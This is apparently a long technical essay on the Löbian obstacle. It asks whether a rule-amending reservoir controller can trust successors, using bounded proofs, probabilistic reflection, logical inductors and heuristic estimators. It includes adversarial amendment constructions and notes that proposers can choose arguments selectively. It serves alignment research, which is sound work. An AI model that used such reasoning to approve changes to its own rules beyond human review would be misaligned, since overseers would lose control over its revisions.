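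| Standard of proof | Proofs it can vouch for | Sentences covered | Sound, if ZFC is consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vₙ | Those in Vₙ₊₁ | All | No |
| Wₙ | Those in Wₙ₊₁ | Π₁ sentences | Yes |
| Tκ | Its own, if κ > 0 | All, with κ reduced by 1 | Yes, for every value of κ |

Within the limits shown, each theory in the table would let Weaver's licensed machine act once it has shown that φ has a proof, or even just that φ either is true or has a proof, without showing which. But Vₙ and Wₙ allow this only when the proofs are in the next theory. Weaver's result about statements covering every n shows that no consistent theory containing Peano arithmetic can allow this for all of its own proofs without some restriction like the one on κ.

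### Weakening the logic

One can also start from a theory weaker than Peano arithmetic instead of adding axioms to it. The logician Dan Willard constructed theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. They cannot prove that any two numbers have a product, so they cannot carry out the usual proof of Gödel's second theorem. Some versions still prove that any two numbers have a sum, but the consistency they prove is only for a restricted kind of proof, which does not allow a general step from P and P → Q to Q. These versions therefore cannot establish condition II, which says that proofs combine in this way.

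These theories look too weak for the controller, which has to reason about long computations, such as what a rewritten gate program will do over many years. A theory without multiplication may be unable to prove that such a computation has a result. For the same reason, knowing that its successor is consistent may not help. The argument for trusting Wₙ₊₁ about the flood line assumed that Wₙ₊₁ could complete the calculation that reveals a flood.

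*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* gives up condition III instead. In a logic of knowledge, that condition means that if an agent knows φ, it also knows that it knows φ. The paper argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which all include or imply this principle, become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences. Its two replacement logics drop the principle for both knowledge and belief, and instead require that an agent believe φ only if, as far as it can tell, it might know φ.

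However, both logics keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Together these lead to a contradiction even without condition III. Take a sentence S equivalent to "the agent does not know S", a kind of sentence the paper says a human-like agent can consider. If the agent knew S, then S would be true, so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know S. This is equivalent to S, so the logic has proved S, and by the rule the agent knows S, which is a contradiction. The paper does not discuss this argument, and its definition of a Löb-safe logic does not exclude it.

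Weaver's assertibility predicate remains consistent with a similar sentence because the theory has no axiom that whatever is assertible is true. Let L state that L is not assertible. If L were true, Weaver's axioms would make it assertible, which contradicts what L states. So L is false. With the missing axiom, L could not be assertible, since it would then be true. But L states that it is not assertible, so it would be both true and false. Without the axiom, one can infer only that if L is assertible, so is a contradiction. The theory must also do without the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, since otherwise it would imply that a contradiction is assertible.

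A controller could not adopt the Löb-safe approach just by deleting an axiom, because Prov would still satisfy condition III. The engineers would have to replace proof with a vaguer notion of knowledge, and the logic does not specify how the controller should apply that notion to a new clause.

### When Löb's theorem helps

Löb's theorem can sometimes give agents trust in their successors without any repair to the logic, as a simple game shows. An endless series of agents, numbered from 0, take turns choosing to quit, explode or continue. An agent that quits gets 0, one that explodes gets −10, and either action ends the game. If agent n continues, it gets 2⁻ⁿ plus whatever the next agent gets. Continuing forever is the best outcome, but continuing is a mistake if the next agent will explode.

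Each agent has a list that pairs actions with amounts, and it checks the larger amounts first. It takes the first action that it can prove, in Peano arithmetic, yields at least the paired amount. Suppose the next agent's list begins with exploding and some amount above −10. Exploding yields exactly −10, so the next agent will not find a proof that exploding yields that much. But if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would find one and explode. The present agent cannot prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it cannot rule out an explosion. It therefore quits if its own list pairs quitting with a suitable amount that quitting provably yields.

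The result changes if Peano arithmetic proves that every agent's list begins with continuing and an amount below 2¹⁻ⁿ, the total from continuing forever. If Peano arithmetic proves that all the agents continue, then it also proves that continuing yields the amount at the top of each list, so every agent finds that proof first and does continue. By Löb's theorem, this implication means that Peano arithmetic proves that they all continue.

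As with the two FairBots, the agents act as the proof predicts because they find the proof. Their success depends on the order in which they consider their options, and they fail if any of them considers exploding before it reaches a suitable entry for continuing. Clause 2 doesn't protect the reservoir controller with a favorable ordering. The engineers decide which proposals to submit and in what order, so the next one could always be Z, the command to keep the gates shut.

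## Does it help to trust only proofs up to a fixed length?

The repairs in the previous section changed the theory the controller uses for its proofs. The engineers could instead keep T and limit the length of the proofs. Clause 2 would then read, "Replace any clause, this one included, when a proof in T of at most n symbols shows that the replacement never lets the water pass the 9-metre flood line", where n is a specific number, such as one million. The flood line stays at 9 metres from here on, so Safe(a) again stands for Safe₉(a).

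Write Provₙ(φ) for "φ has a proof in T of at most n symbols". For any fixed n and any fixed sentence φ, T proves the statement of trust

Provₙ(φ) → φ

There are two cases:

- If φ has a proof of at most n symbols, T proves φ, and therefore proves every implication that ends in φ.
- If φ has no such proof, T can go through every string of at most n symbols and show that none of them is a proof of φ. T then refutes Provₙ(φ), and an implication with a false first part is true.

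Löb's theorem seems to rule this out when φ is unprovable, but with the limit in place, its proof fails at the step from line 9 to line 10. In line 9, T proves the self-referential sentence L, and in line 10 it proves that L has a proof. Line 10 now requires a proof of L with at most n symbols, and the proof that ends in line 9 may be longer.

T can even prove the general endorsement of the new clause 2:

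for every amendment a, Provₙ(Safe(a)) → Safe(a)

The last line of a proof of Safe(a) contains the text of a, so an amendment with more than n symbols cannot have a proof of at most n symbols. That leaves finitely many amendments, which T can consider one at a time. T can therefore prove that N, which restates the present charter, is safe. The gates hold the water until the next amendment, and that amendment is safe because it has a proof of at most n symbols. T could not prove this when clause 2 accepted proofs of any length.

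The limit does not make T more reliable, since a short proof can also rest on a false axiom about the river.

### The cost of the search

Suppose T uses an alphabet of 16 symbols and n is 100. There are about 3 × 10¹²⁰ strings of at most 100 symbols, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need roughly 10⁹⁵ years. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with n, as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) point out in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, and in this example each further symbol multiplies the time by 16. A proof that rejects the strings one by one is at least as long as the list of strings, so the controller could never accept it under a limit of n symbols.

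T has much shorter proofs. To start with consistency, let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1". In 1979 the logician Harvey Friedman showed that T's proofs of these sentences need at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that depends on T, and asked whether a polynomial in n is enough. Pudlák found in the 1980s that it is enough for many theories, including Peano arithmetic, and he reviews the result in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016).

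The short proofs rely on a definition of truth. Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that defines truth for every sentence of T, but a proof of at most n symbols contains only sentences of limited complexity, and T can define truth for those. T then proves that its axioms are true in this limited sense, that the rules of inference preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. As n grows, the truth definitions get longer, so the proofs grow too, but only polynomially.

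The same argument shows that the last line of any such proof is true, whatever that line is. So it should also give T a polynomial-length proof of the general endorsement, although Pudlák states the bound only for consistency. The engineers would do well to add only finitely many axioms about the dam to Peano arithmetic, because if one of Pudlák's conjectures is true, some theories with infinitely many axioms have no polynomial-length proofs of their own Con(n).

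*Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, a message on a mailing list for logicians, suggests that the polynomial bound has little philosophical interest, because anyone convinced by proofs in T presumably already accepts that T is consistent. But the length of the proof matters for the controller, because clause 2 requires a proof regardless of what anyone already believes.

### A successor with the same limit

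Friedman's lower bound uses the sentence "I have no proof in T of at most n symbols". If the sentence had such a proof, it would be false, and T could prove it false by checking that proof, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the sentence is true and all its proofs have more than n symbols. A short proof derives the sentence from a consistency statement, so the consistency statement must also have only long proofs. That statement has to cover proofs somewhat longer than n symbols, because checking the sentence's supposed proof in T takes extra lines, which is why the bound is n^ε instead of n.

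Pudlák gives tighter bounds for systems in which a proof may introduce a name for something it has shown to exist. In these systems, the lower bound is a constant multiple of n/(log n)², and the upper bound is a constant multiple of n for many theories with finitely many axioms.

None of these bounds settles whether T can prove Con(n) within n symbols. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) ask in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* whether about n symbols are enough. They call this the bounded consistency problem and know of no solution. They encountered it while working out how programs that read each other's source code would play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some programs cooperate only after proving that another program's search for a proof has failed, and proving this may take more resources than the search.

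But the controller needs more than Con(n). In the previous section, trusting the next theory to be consistent was enough, because a calculation would reveal any flood and the theory could prove the result. If the flood comes only after centuries, that proof may be far longer than n symbols, so Con(n) does not cover it.

A variation on Friedman's sentence almost settles the question for the general endorsement. Suppose amendment X reads: "Keep the water between 3 and 7 metres and accept no further amendments. Meanwhile, search all strings of at most n symbols for a proof of Safe(X). If the search finds one, shut the gates for good." If such a proof existed, X would find it, shut the gates and cause a flood. T could verify this, which would contradict its proof of Safe(X). So if T is consistent, it has no proof of Safe(X) within n symbols, the search fails, and X is safe.

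Suppose T had a general endorsement whose proof was comfortably shorter than n symbols. Applied to X, it implies that if Safe(X) has a proof within the limit, X is safe. But by the text of X, such a proof would also make X unsafe. So no such proof exists, and X is safe. This argument adds only a few lines to the proof of the general endorsement, and those lines grow with n only because they include the number n, which takes about log n symbols to write. The result would be a proof of Safe(X) within n symbols, which a consistent T does not have.

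Proving a general endorsement of a rule with limit n therefore takes at least n symbols, less some multiple of log n. This is an inference from the method behind Friedman's bound, not a published theorem about charters. The inferred bound applies to both Safe(N) and Safe(A), since each implies that every amendment with a proof of at most n symbols is safe. The controller could approve a successor with the same limit only if the shortest proof had a length between this lower bound and n, and the known upper bounds give no reason to think it does.

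A length limit also affects amendment D, which lets the controller accept proofs in a stronger theory. If the stronger theory is consistent, T can prove by a finite search that the stronger theory yields no contradiction within n symbols, even when T cannot prove it consistent. However, these proofs may be impractically long. Pudlák conjectures that if the stronger theory proves T consistent, T has no polynomial-length proofs of these statements. A proof of this conjecture would imply that P ≠ NP, the unproved claim that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check.

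Peano arithmetic nevertheless has fairly short proofs that some stronger theories are consistent up to a fixed length. Freund and Pakhomov add to Peano arithmetic a "slow consistency" statement, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove but which is too weak to imply the ordinary consistency of Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic has proofs, of length polynomial in n, that the enlarged theory has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. In the reservoir example, ruling out short contradictions would still not be a guarantee about the water.

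### One proof for every limit

T proves Con(n) for each n, but the proofs differ and get longer as n grows. If a single proof covered every n, substituting a particular number into its conclusion would add only about log n symbols. For large n, the resulting proof would be shorter than n^ε, which contradicts the lower bound. Gödel's second theorem thus follows from the lower bound, as both Pudlák and *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) observe.

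Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem*, shows that a single proof also brings back Löb's conclusion for bounded proofs. Let φ[k] be a statement about a number k. Suppose that for some k₁, T proves

for every k > k₁, Provₖ(φ[k]) → φ[k]

Then there is a number k₂ such that φ[k] has a proof in T of at most k symbols for every k > k₂, that is, for all sufficiently large k. The theorem does not give the value of k₂ or any conclusion about φ[k] when k ≤ k₂.

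The argument repeats the eleven lines of Löb's proof while keeping count of symbols. The self-referential sentence now uses a second limit g, much smaller than k:

L[k] ↔ (Prov_g(L[k]) → φ[k])

Because the hypothesis has one proof for all k, T can derive L[k] once for general k and then substitute a particular number. The length of the resulting proof of L[k] grows only about as fast as log k. For large k it is less than g symbols, so line 10, which failed for a single fixed limit, now works. The remaining lines prove φ[k] within k symbols.

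Critch assumed that the formal system can express every computable function, that it can write the number k in about log k symbols, and that it allows abbreviations. Critch also assumed that the system can verify a proof of ℓ symbols with another proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues remove the need for abbreviations and replace the last assumption with a theorem about a specific system, Peano arithmetic with one added axiom about the two moves in the game. In that system, the length of the verifying proof is at most a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16. This bound is enough because the proofs to be verified have length at most a power of log k, and a polynomial in that length is still far below k when k is large. They checked the whole development in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The Lean code is about 159,000 lines long, and language models wrote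 most of it.

The threshold could be very large. Even if the proofs to be verified had only log₂ k symbols and the overhead of verifying a proof of ℓ symbols were exactly ℓ¹⁶, k would have to exceed about 3.5 × 10³² before the overhead fell below k. The true overhead may be far lower than the bound, but the engineers cannot tell from the theorem whether a limit of one million is above k₂.

Critch's theorem implies that two FairBots still cooperate if each searches only for proofs of at most k symbols, as long as k is large enough. The theorem applies because one short proof in T shows, for every k, that they cooperate if they find a proof that they will. Critch concludes in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that infinite computing resources are not the cause of such results.

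Limiting proof length therefore doesn't fix a badly worded charter either. Suppose the engineers use the circular definition from earlier, which calls an amendment "acceptable" if it is safe or if T proves it acceptable, but count only proofs of at most k symbols. T can prove the statement of trust for every k at once, directly from the definition. For all sufficiently large k, it then has a proof within the limit that Z, the order to keep the gates shut, is acceptable.

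### Fixed, falling and rising limits

A charter that fixes n can have a general endorsement, but the controller cannot use it. The engineers could check the polynomial-length proof on a larger machine before installing the charter, and would then know that the charter is safe if T is sound. Once the charter was installed, the controller would refuse amendment A, and any other amendment that leaves clause 2 in force with the same limit, unless there was a proof whose length fell in the narrow gap below n. It could still adopt F, which ends further amendment, if the argument about the gates and the inflow fits within n symbols.

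Adding the general endorsement to T as an axiom does not help the controller. The axiom applies only to proofs of at most n symbols in the original T, but the controller would now accept proofs of that length in the enlarged theory. A short proof that uses the axiom may correspond to a very long proof in T, which the axiom does not cover.

The controller can approve successors if each amendment lowers the length limit n. Its current limit must be large enough to fit both a general endorsement for the next limit and the argument about the gates. The table starts from 10¹⁶ symbols, or ten petabytes at one byte each, and shows the largest limit each successor could have under two invented assumptions about how long these proofs are.

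| Amendments adopted | Limit if vouching for m takes m² symbols | Limit if vouching for m takes 10m symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| 3 | 100 | 10¹³ |

To gain one more amendment, the engineers must square the starting limit if the required proof length grows quadratically, but only multiply it by ten if the growth is linear. Pudlák's linear upper bound gives some hope of linear growth, but he proved it for consistency. Either way, the chain ends when the limit is too small for a useful proof. The controllers all use the same theory, rather than descending through T(3), T(2) and T(1), so later ones lose only the longer proofs.

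Raising n is the hardest case. To move from n to m, the controller needs a proof of at most n symbols that a rule with limit m is safe. The argument about X shows that any such proof has at least m − c log₂ m symbols, for some constant c. A controller with a limit of one million could therefore raise it by at most about 20c symbols, since log₂ of a million is about 20. The engineers could use their larger machine to endorse a rise to two million. But if clause 2 let the controller act on that machine's result, the machine's limit would become the charter's real limit.

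An amendment can also raise the limit without changing n. A checker that accepts abbreviated proofs, like the higher levels of Milawa, may accept a million-symbol proof that would take a billion symbols to write out in full. Amendment C was a good candidate for relative endorsement when length did not matter, but under a limit it fails the relative test if its checker works this way.

Finally, the charter might raise n by one symbol every day, without any amendment. The engineers could then get any valid proof accepted by waiting long enough, so proving this charter safe would mean proving the general endorsement for proofs of every length. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T cannot do this. If n stopped rising at ten million symbols, T could prove the charter safe again, because its safety would depend only on proofs up to that length.

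## Can an agent that reasons in probabilities trust its own later judgements?

Engineers seldom prove that a dam will hold; they estimate the risk and accept it if it is small enough. Clause 2 could likewise let the controller adopt any replacement it judges at least 95 percent likely to keep the water below 9 metres. To approve amendment A, the controller would then have to believe that whatever it later judges 95 percent safe is about that safe. Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding belief about proofs, but high probability doesn't follow all the same rules as proof.

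### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

To reason about its later judgements, the controller needs a language that can describe its own probabilities. Tarski's theorem shows that a language cannot define its own truth. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can still contain a function for its own probabilities, a result they found at a workshop hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls this result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

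Let P(φ) be the probability a system assigns to φ, and let P('φ') be the expression that sentences in its language use for that number. The system is coherent if tautologies get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) is always the sum of the probabilities of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ". It should also give probability 1 to every theorem of T. Ideally it would know its own probabilities exactly, so that for all fractions a and b

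a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why no coherent system can do this. Let G be the sentence "P('G') < 1". If P(G) is below 1, the system is certain of that fact, which is G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, the system is certain that P('G') is below 1, so by the other half of the principle P(G) is below 1.

Christiano and his co-authors therefore kept only one half:

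if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

Such a system can know its own probabilities to within any nonzero margin of error, but it may not know their exact values. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%."

- If the system assigns 40 percent, it is certain that its probability is above 30 percent. The sentence is then certainly false and should get 0.
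- If it assigns 20 percent, it is certain that its probability is below 30 percent. The sentence is then certainly true and should get 1.
- If it assigns exactly 30 percent, it is certain only that its probability is very close to 30 percent. It can think there is a 30 percent chance that the figure is slightly under 30 and a 70 percent chance that it is not. The sentence claims that the figure is under 30, so its probability is 30 percent, as assumed.

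The proof that such a system exists starts from all the coherent ways of assigning probabilities. It matches each assignment P with the set of assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement that one of P's values lies within a given range. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, then implies that some P belongs to its own set, so it gives probability 1 to every such statement about its own values. But the theorem gives no method for calculating P.

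No program can calculate a coherent P to arbitrary accuracy. If one could, it could also go through all the sentences of the language in order and add each sentence or its negation to T, always choosing one that keeps the probability of the whole collection above zero. The program would then generate a consistent theory that settles every question of arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser, rules out.

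The system also cannot endorse itself in general. According to the *Walkthrough*, a contradiction follows if P assigns probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the reflection principle. Yudkowsky did not claim to have removed the Löbian obstacle. He thought doing so would require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

### Where Löb's argument breaks

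*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* points out that Löb's theorem holds for any notion, such as knowledge, that meets three conditions. High probability nearly meets them. If a system is certain of φ, it is certain that its probability for φ is as close to 1 as one likes (condition I). High probabilities for P → Q and P give a fairly high probability for Q (condition II). Condition III holds only if the threshold is lowered slightly. A system that gives φ at least 96 percent can be practically certain that it gives φ at least 95 percent, but not at least 96 percent.

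To see the effect of that margin, suppose the system is certain of the statement of trust "if P('φ') ≥ 0.9, then φ". As in Löb's proof, take a self-referential sentence L, this time equivalent to

if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then φ

Now suppose that P('L') is at least 0.96.

1. Allowing for the margin, the system is at least 99 percent sure that P('L') ≥ 0.95.
2. It is at least 96 percent sure of L, which says that φ follows from P('L') ≥ 0.95.
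3. So it is at least 95 percent sure of φ, since the two possible errors add up to at most 5 percent.
4. By the statement of trust, φ is true.

The system has now derived "if P('L') ≥ 0.96, then φ". The next step in Löb's proof would be to conclude L, but the threshold in L is 0.95, and the argument does not cover probabilities between 0.95 and 0.96. A smaller margin would narrow this gap but not close it.

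A counterexample shows that no other proof can work either. Let φ be 0 = 1. A system that knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1 can work out that P('0 = 1') is below 0.9. It is therefore certain that "if P('0 = 1') ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. If Löb's theorem held for high probability, the system would have to be certain that 0 = 1.

So a system can be certain of a statement of trust without being certain of that statement's conclusion, which Löb's theorem rules out for proofs. It still cannot be certain of every such statement. Let G now be the sentence "P('G') < 0.9". The statement "if P('G') ≥ 0.9, then G" amounts to "if G is false, then G is true", which is equivalent to G. A system that was certain of it would give G probability 1. By the reflection principle, it would then be certain that P('G') is above 0.9, and so that G is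 false. High probability therefore does not give the controller a soundness schema either. Löb's theorem also still applies to Prov, so a controller whose charter requires proofs gains nothing from also calculating probabilities.

Henkin asked about the sentence "T proves this sentence", and its probabilistic counterpart is "this sentence is probably true". *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (qmaurmann, 2014) describes an attempt to analyse such sentences by proving a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. The reflection principle alone does not settle them, because a system can be certain of the sentence or of its negation and be right either way. The badly worded charter counted any amendment proved acceptable as acceptable, so Löb's theorem forced the controller to accept Z, the order to keep the gates shut. If the charter instead required the controller to judge the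 amendment over 95 percent likely to be acceptable, the controller could consistently accept or reject Z.

### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that a computer can run. Its probabilities have to be coherent only in the limit of unlimited computing time. On each day n, the system assigns every sentence φ a probability Pₙ(φ), while a slow program lists the theorems of T one by one. The system should anticipate that program's output, for instance by assigning about 10 percent to "the nth digit of π is a 7" when n is too large for it to calculate the digit.

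"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so Pₙ(φ) = 0.3 means anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents on day n. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling that a program can write out in polynomial time. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so it may cut its purchases steeply as the price nears 30 cents, but it cannot jump from a large order to none at a single price. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

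Garrabrant and colleagues construct one by combining all the traders into a single large trader. They give each trader a budget and add more traders every day. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the large trader can gain very little, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Another fixed-point theorem, Brouwer's, guarantees that such prices exist. The algorithm needs only an approximation, which it can find by trying one set of prices after another.

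Logical inductors handle the 30 percent sentence much as the 2013 system does. If each day has its own version of the sentence, referring to that day's prices, the prices of these versions converge to 30 cents, and no efficient trader can predict whether the next one will be above or below 30.

Logical inductors also come to trust T more than short proofs in T can justify. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that T has no proof of a contradiction within f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases. The same is true of any consistent stronger theory. If a theory is inconsistent, the inductor learns to expect a contradiction long before anyone finds it. This could give some support to Amendment D, which would let the controller use a stronger theory, but a consistent theory can still contain a false axiom about the river.

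### The self-trust theorem

Let f(n) be some day after day n, and let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be sentences that a program can write out efficiently. Choose a probability pₙ and a small positive number δₙ for each day. Theorem 4.12.4 in *Logical Induction* states that

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · w] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[w]

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expected value on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The weight w depends on the probability the inductor gives φₙ on the later day f(n). It is 0 if that probability is at most pₙ, 1 if it is more than δₙ above pₙ, and rises linearly in between. The sign ≳ means the left side is at least the right side minus an error that shrinks to zero as n grows.

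Dividing both sides by Eₙ[w] shows roughly that, conditional on later being more than 95 percent confident of φ, the inductor is now at least about 95 percent confident of φ, even if it currently considers φ unlikely. Suppose it assigns φ a probability of 40 percent and assigns a 30 percent chance to later being more than 95 percent confident of φ. It should then assign at least 28.5 percent to the possibility that its later self is that confident and φ is true.

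The division is safe only while Eₙ[w] is much larger than the error. If the error is 0.01, the 28.5 percent figure falls to 27.5 percent, and the inductor's confidence given its later confidence is still about 92 percent. But if the inductor assigns only a 1 percent chance to becoming confident, the same error is enough to cancel the guarantee. The theorem therefore guarantees little about judgements that the inductor thinks it is very unlikely to make.

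The gradual weight keeps the theorem true for paradoxical sentences. Let φₙ be the sentence "on day f(n), my probability will be below 95 percent". If the later probability is 95 percent or more, φₙ is false, and the inductor's present probabilities reflect this. It should not trust its later self in that case, so the theorem would be false with a sharp cut-off. The later probability stays so close to 95 percent that, with the gradual weight and pₙ = 0.95, w is nearly 0 and so are both sides of the inequality. With pₙ = 0.94 and a small δₙ, w is 1, and the inductor's present confidence is about 95 percent, as the theorem requires. The inductor trusts its later self about whether the probability is near 95 percent, but not about which side of 95 percent it is on.

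### A 95 percent rule for the reservoir

A charter with a sharp cut-off runs into the same trouble. Suppose clause 2 tells the controller to adopt any amendment whose safety has a probability of at least 95 percent on the day of the decision, and the engineers submit this amendment K:

"If the probability of Safe(K) was at least 95 percent on the day of the decision, shut the gates for good. Otherwise keep the water between 3 and 7 metres and accept no further amendments."

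K is safe exactly when its probability is below 95 percent, so the controller adopts K exactly when K is unsafe. If the engineers submit a new version every day, the probabilities approach 95 percent. If they stayed below it forever, every version would be safe, and a trader could grow rich by buying shares at just under 95 cents that always pay a dollar. Some version's probability must therefore eventually reach 95 percent, at which point the controller adopts that version and floods the town.

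The remedy is to make adoption gradual too. The controller could adopt each new version of K at random, with a chance that rises from 0 when the version's probability of being safe is 95 percent to 1 when it is 96 percent. That probability soon exceeds 95 percent by so little, if at all, that the chance of adoption is close to 0. If the engineers moved K's trigger to 95.5 percent, the controller would adopt about half of the versions, and about 4.5 percent of those would be unsafe, which is within the risk the charter allows.

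With this change, the chance of adoption equals the weight w in the self-trust theorem, so the theorem applies directly to amendment A. Applying it to charters is an inference, since the theorem is about beliefs in general. Today's controller does not know which amendment will follow A, but φₙ can be "the proposal submitted on day f(n) is safe". By the theorem, the controller then expects at least about 95 percent of what it later adopts to be safe. T could not take this step from Prov(Safe(b)) to Safe(b). The controller has to take it only once, because Safe(b) already covers every amendment that may follow b. If the charter required checking only whether the water stays down until the next amendment, the risks would add up from one amendment to the next.

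The controller may still narrowly refuse A. If it is 99 percent sure that the gates will hold until the next amendment and 95 percent sure that the next amendment is safe, its confidence in A could be as low as 94 percent. It would approve A if it expected the confidence behind its later judgements to be well above the threshold.

The word "never" causes more trouble, because a safety claim can be true even if T does not prove it. The inductor's probability then settles somewhere strictly between 0 and 1, and nothing ensures that it settles above 95 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this happens with the sentence "T is consistent". The engineers could avoid the problem by replacing "never" with a very long period. Suppose a program simulates the dam and stops if the water passes 9 metres. If the program never stops, the inductor's probability that it will stop within f(n) steps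 approaches 0, for any computable f. The controller can therefore become confident that there will be no flood within any period the engineers can specify, even when T cannot prove that there will never be one.

### What self-trust leaves open

All of these guarantees concern what happens as n grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the convergence bounds are poor and the algorithm is impractical. A logical inductor would still be one if someone rewrote its prices for the first million days. A controller could therefore satisfy every theorem above and still be certain for its first million days that Z is safe. The engineers can't use the self-trust theorem to work out when the controller becomes trustworthy.

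The theorem also covers only an agent's beliefs, not how it should act on them. A logical inductor does not choose which questions to work on first, so it may spend years on the digits of π before it assesses an urgent amendment. Whether an agent with such beliefs has any reason to keep its revision rule depends on its goals. Inductors deal with uncertainty about what follows from the axioms, so for the controller to forecast rainfall, the engineers would have to supply measurements of the river as further axioms.

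For rule amendments, the main limitation is that Pₙ and P_f(n) come from the same inductor. Raising the threshold from 95 to 99 percent is not a problem, because the controller would adopt nothing it would have refused before. But if another program replaces the inductor, the self-trust theorem gives the old inductor no reason to trust the new program's probabilities.

The new program's trust in itself is not evidence that it is reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a new axiom, as one updates on evidence, produces another logical inductor. Suppose T is consistent and the new axiom is "T is inconsistent", which T cannot refute. The new inductor still satisfies the self-trust theorem, although it believes something false about T. The old inductor would need other grounds for relying on the new one, such as a record of successful predictions.

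### Estimators that weigh arguments

A logical inductor learns from experience which kinds of sentence tend to be true. The engineers might prefer a program that reads their reasons for an amendment, as a proof checker does, but accepts reasons that fall short of proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call such a program a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and estimates the quantity based on those arguments.

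The main example is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we don't know how the primality of x affects that of x + 2, we can treat the two as independent and multiply their probabilities, which predicts infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved this.

In an appendix, they conjecture that a heuristic estimator could trust itself. They consider this plausible, and Löb's theorem does not seem to them to apply to estimates of this kind. They could hardly prove the conjecture yet, because they know of no estimator that meets even their six basic requirements. These include that the estimate of a sum equal the sum of the estimates, and that the estimator respect proofs.

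A 95 percent threshold would also mean less with such an estimator, because its probabilities do not include the risk that a further argument will overturn them. The argument about twin primes would equally give probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until someone points out that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues add that a person who searches for misleading arguments can usually find them, even if every argument is valid. Engineers who wanted a particular amendment could submit only the considerations in its favour, whereas leaving out considerations cannot make a valid proof invalid.

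Later work has made the idea of self-trust more precise without settling the conjecture. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, start from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given the set of arguments Π. If Π′ is a part of Π, they want

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

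An estimator that has seen only some of the arguments should expect further arguments to leave its estimate unchanged on average. For example, suppose it is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, it expects each digit to be 4.5 on average, so its estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Before seeing that proof, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90 on average, since it cannot know whether the digit will be high or low.

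Christiano and colleagues point out that an estimator might meet this condition simply by repeating its present estimate whenever it is asked to predict a later one. It would then satisfy the condition even if all its other estimates were wrong. So the controller could not rely on this condition to screen out a bad estimator that the engineers proposed as a rule amendment.

They therefore also consider an external standard, which requires the errors to average zero over a known range of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. This is hard even in narrow cases. For the problem of estimating the average product of random quantities that follow a joint normal distribution, they prove that calculating an accurate linear estimator, the simplest kind, is #P-hard. That makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. They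 conjecture that no other accurate estimator for this problem is practical to calculate either, though approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions about the predictors.

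## Does an expected-utility agent have reason to keep or change its revision rule?

An agent that trusts its later beliefs might still want to control its later choices by rewriting its revision rule. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues studied this for agents that maximise expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They call their results mathematical sketches, and according to *Understanding Trust Overview Presentations*, their group had been working together only since mid-January.

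In their terms, one decision-maker trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it could. The two may be the same agent at different times. Trust depends on which modifications are possible. A controller might leave its later self alone if it could only jam the gates, but not if it could install a better program. Indifference also counts as trust, because the definition excludes only a strict preference for modifying.

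### Committing in advance

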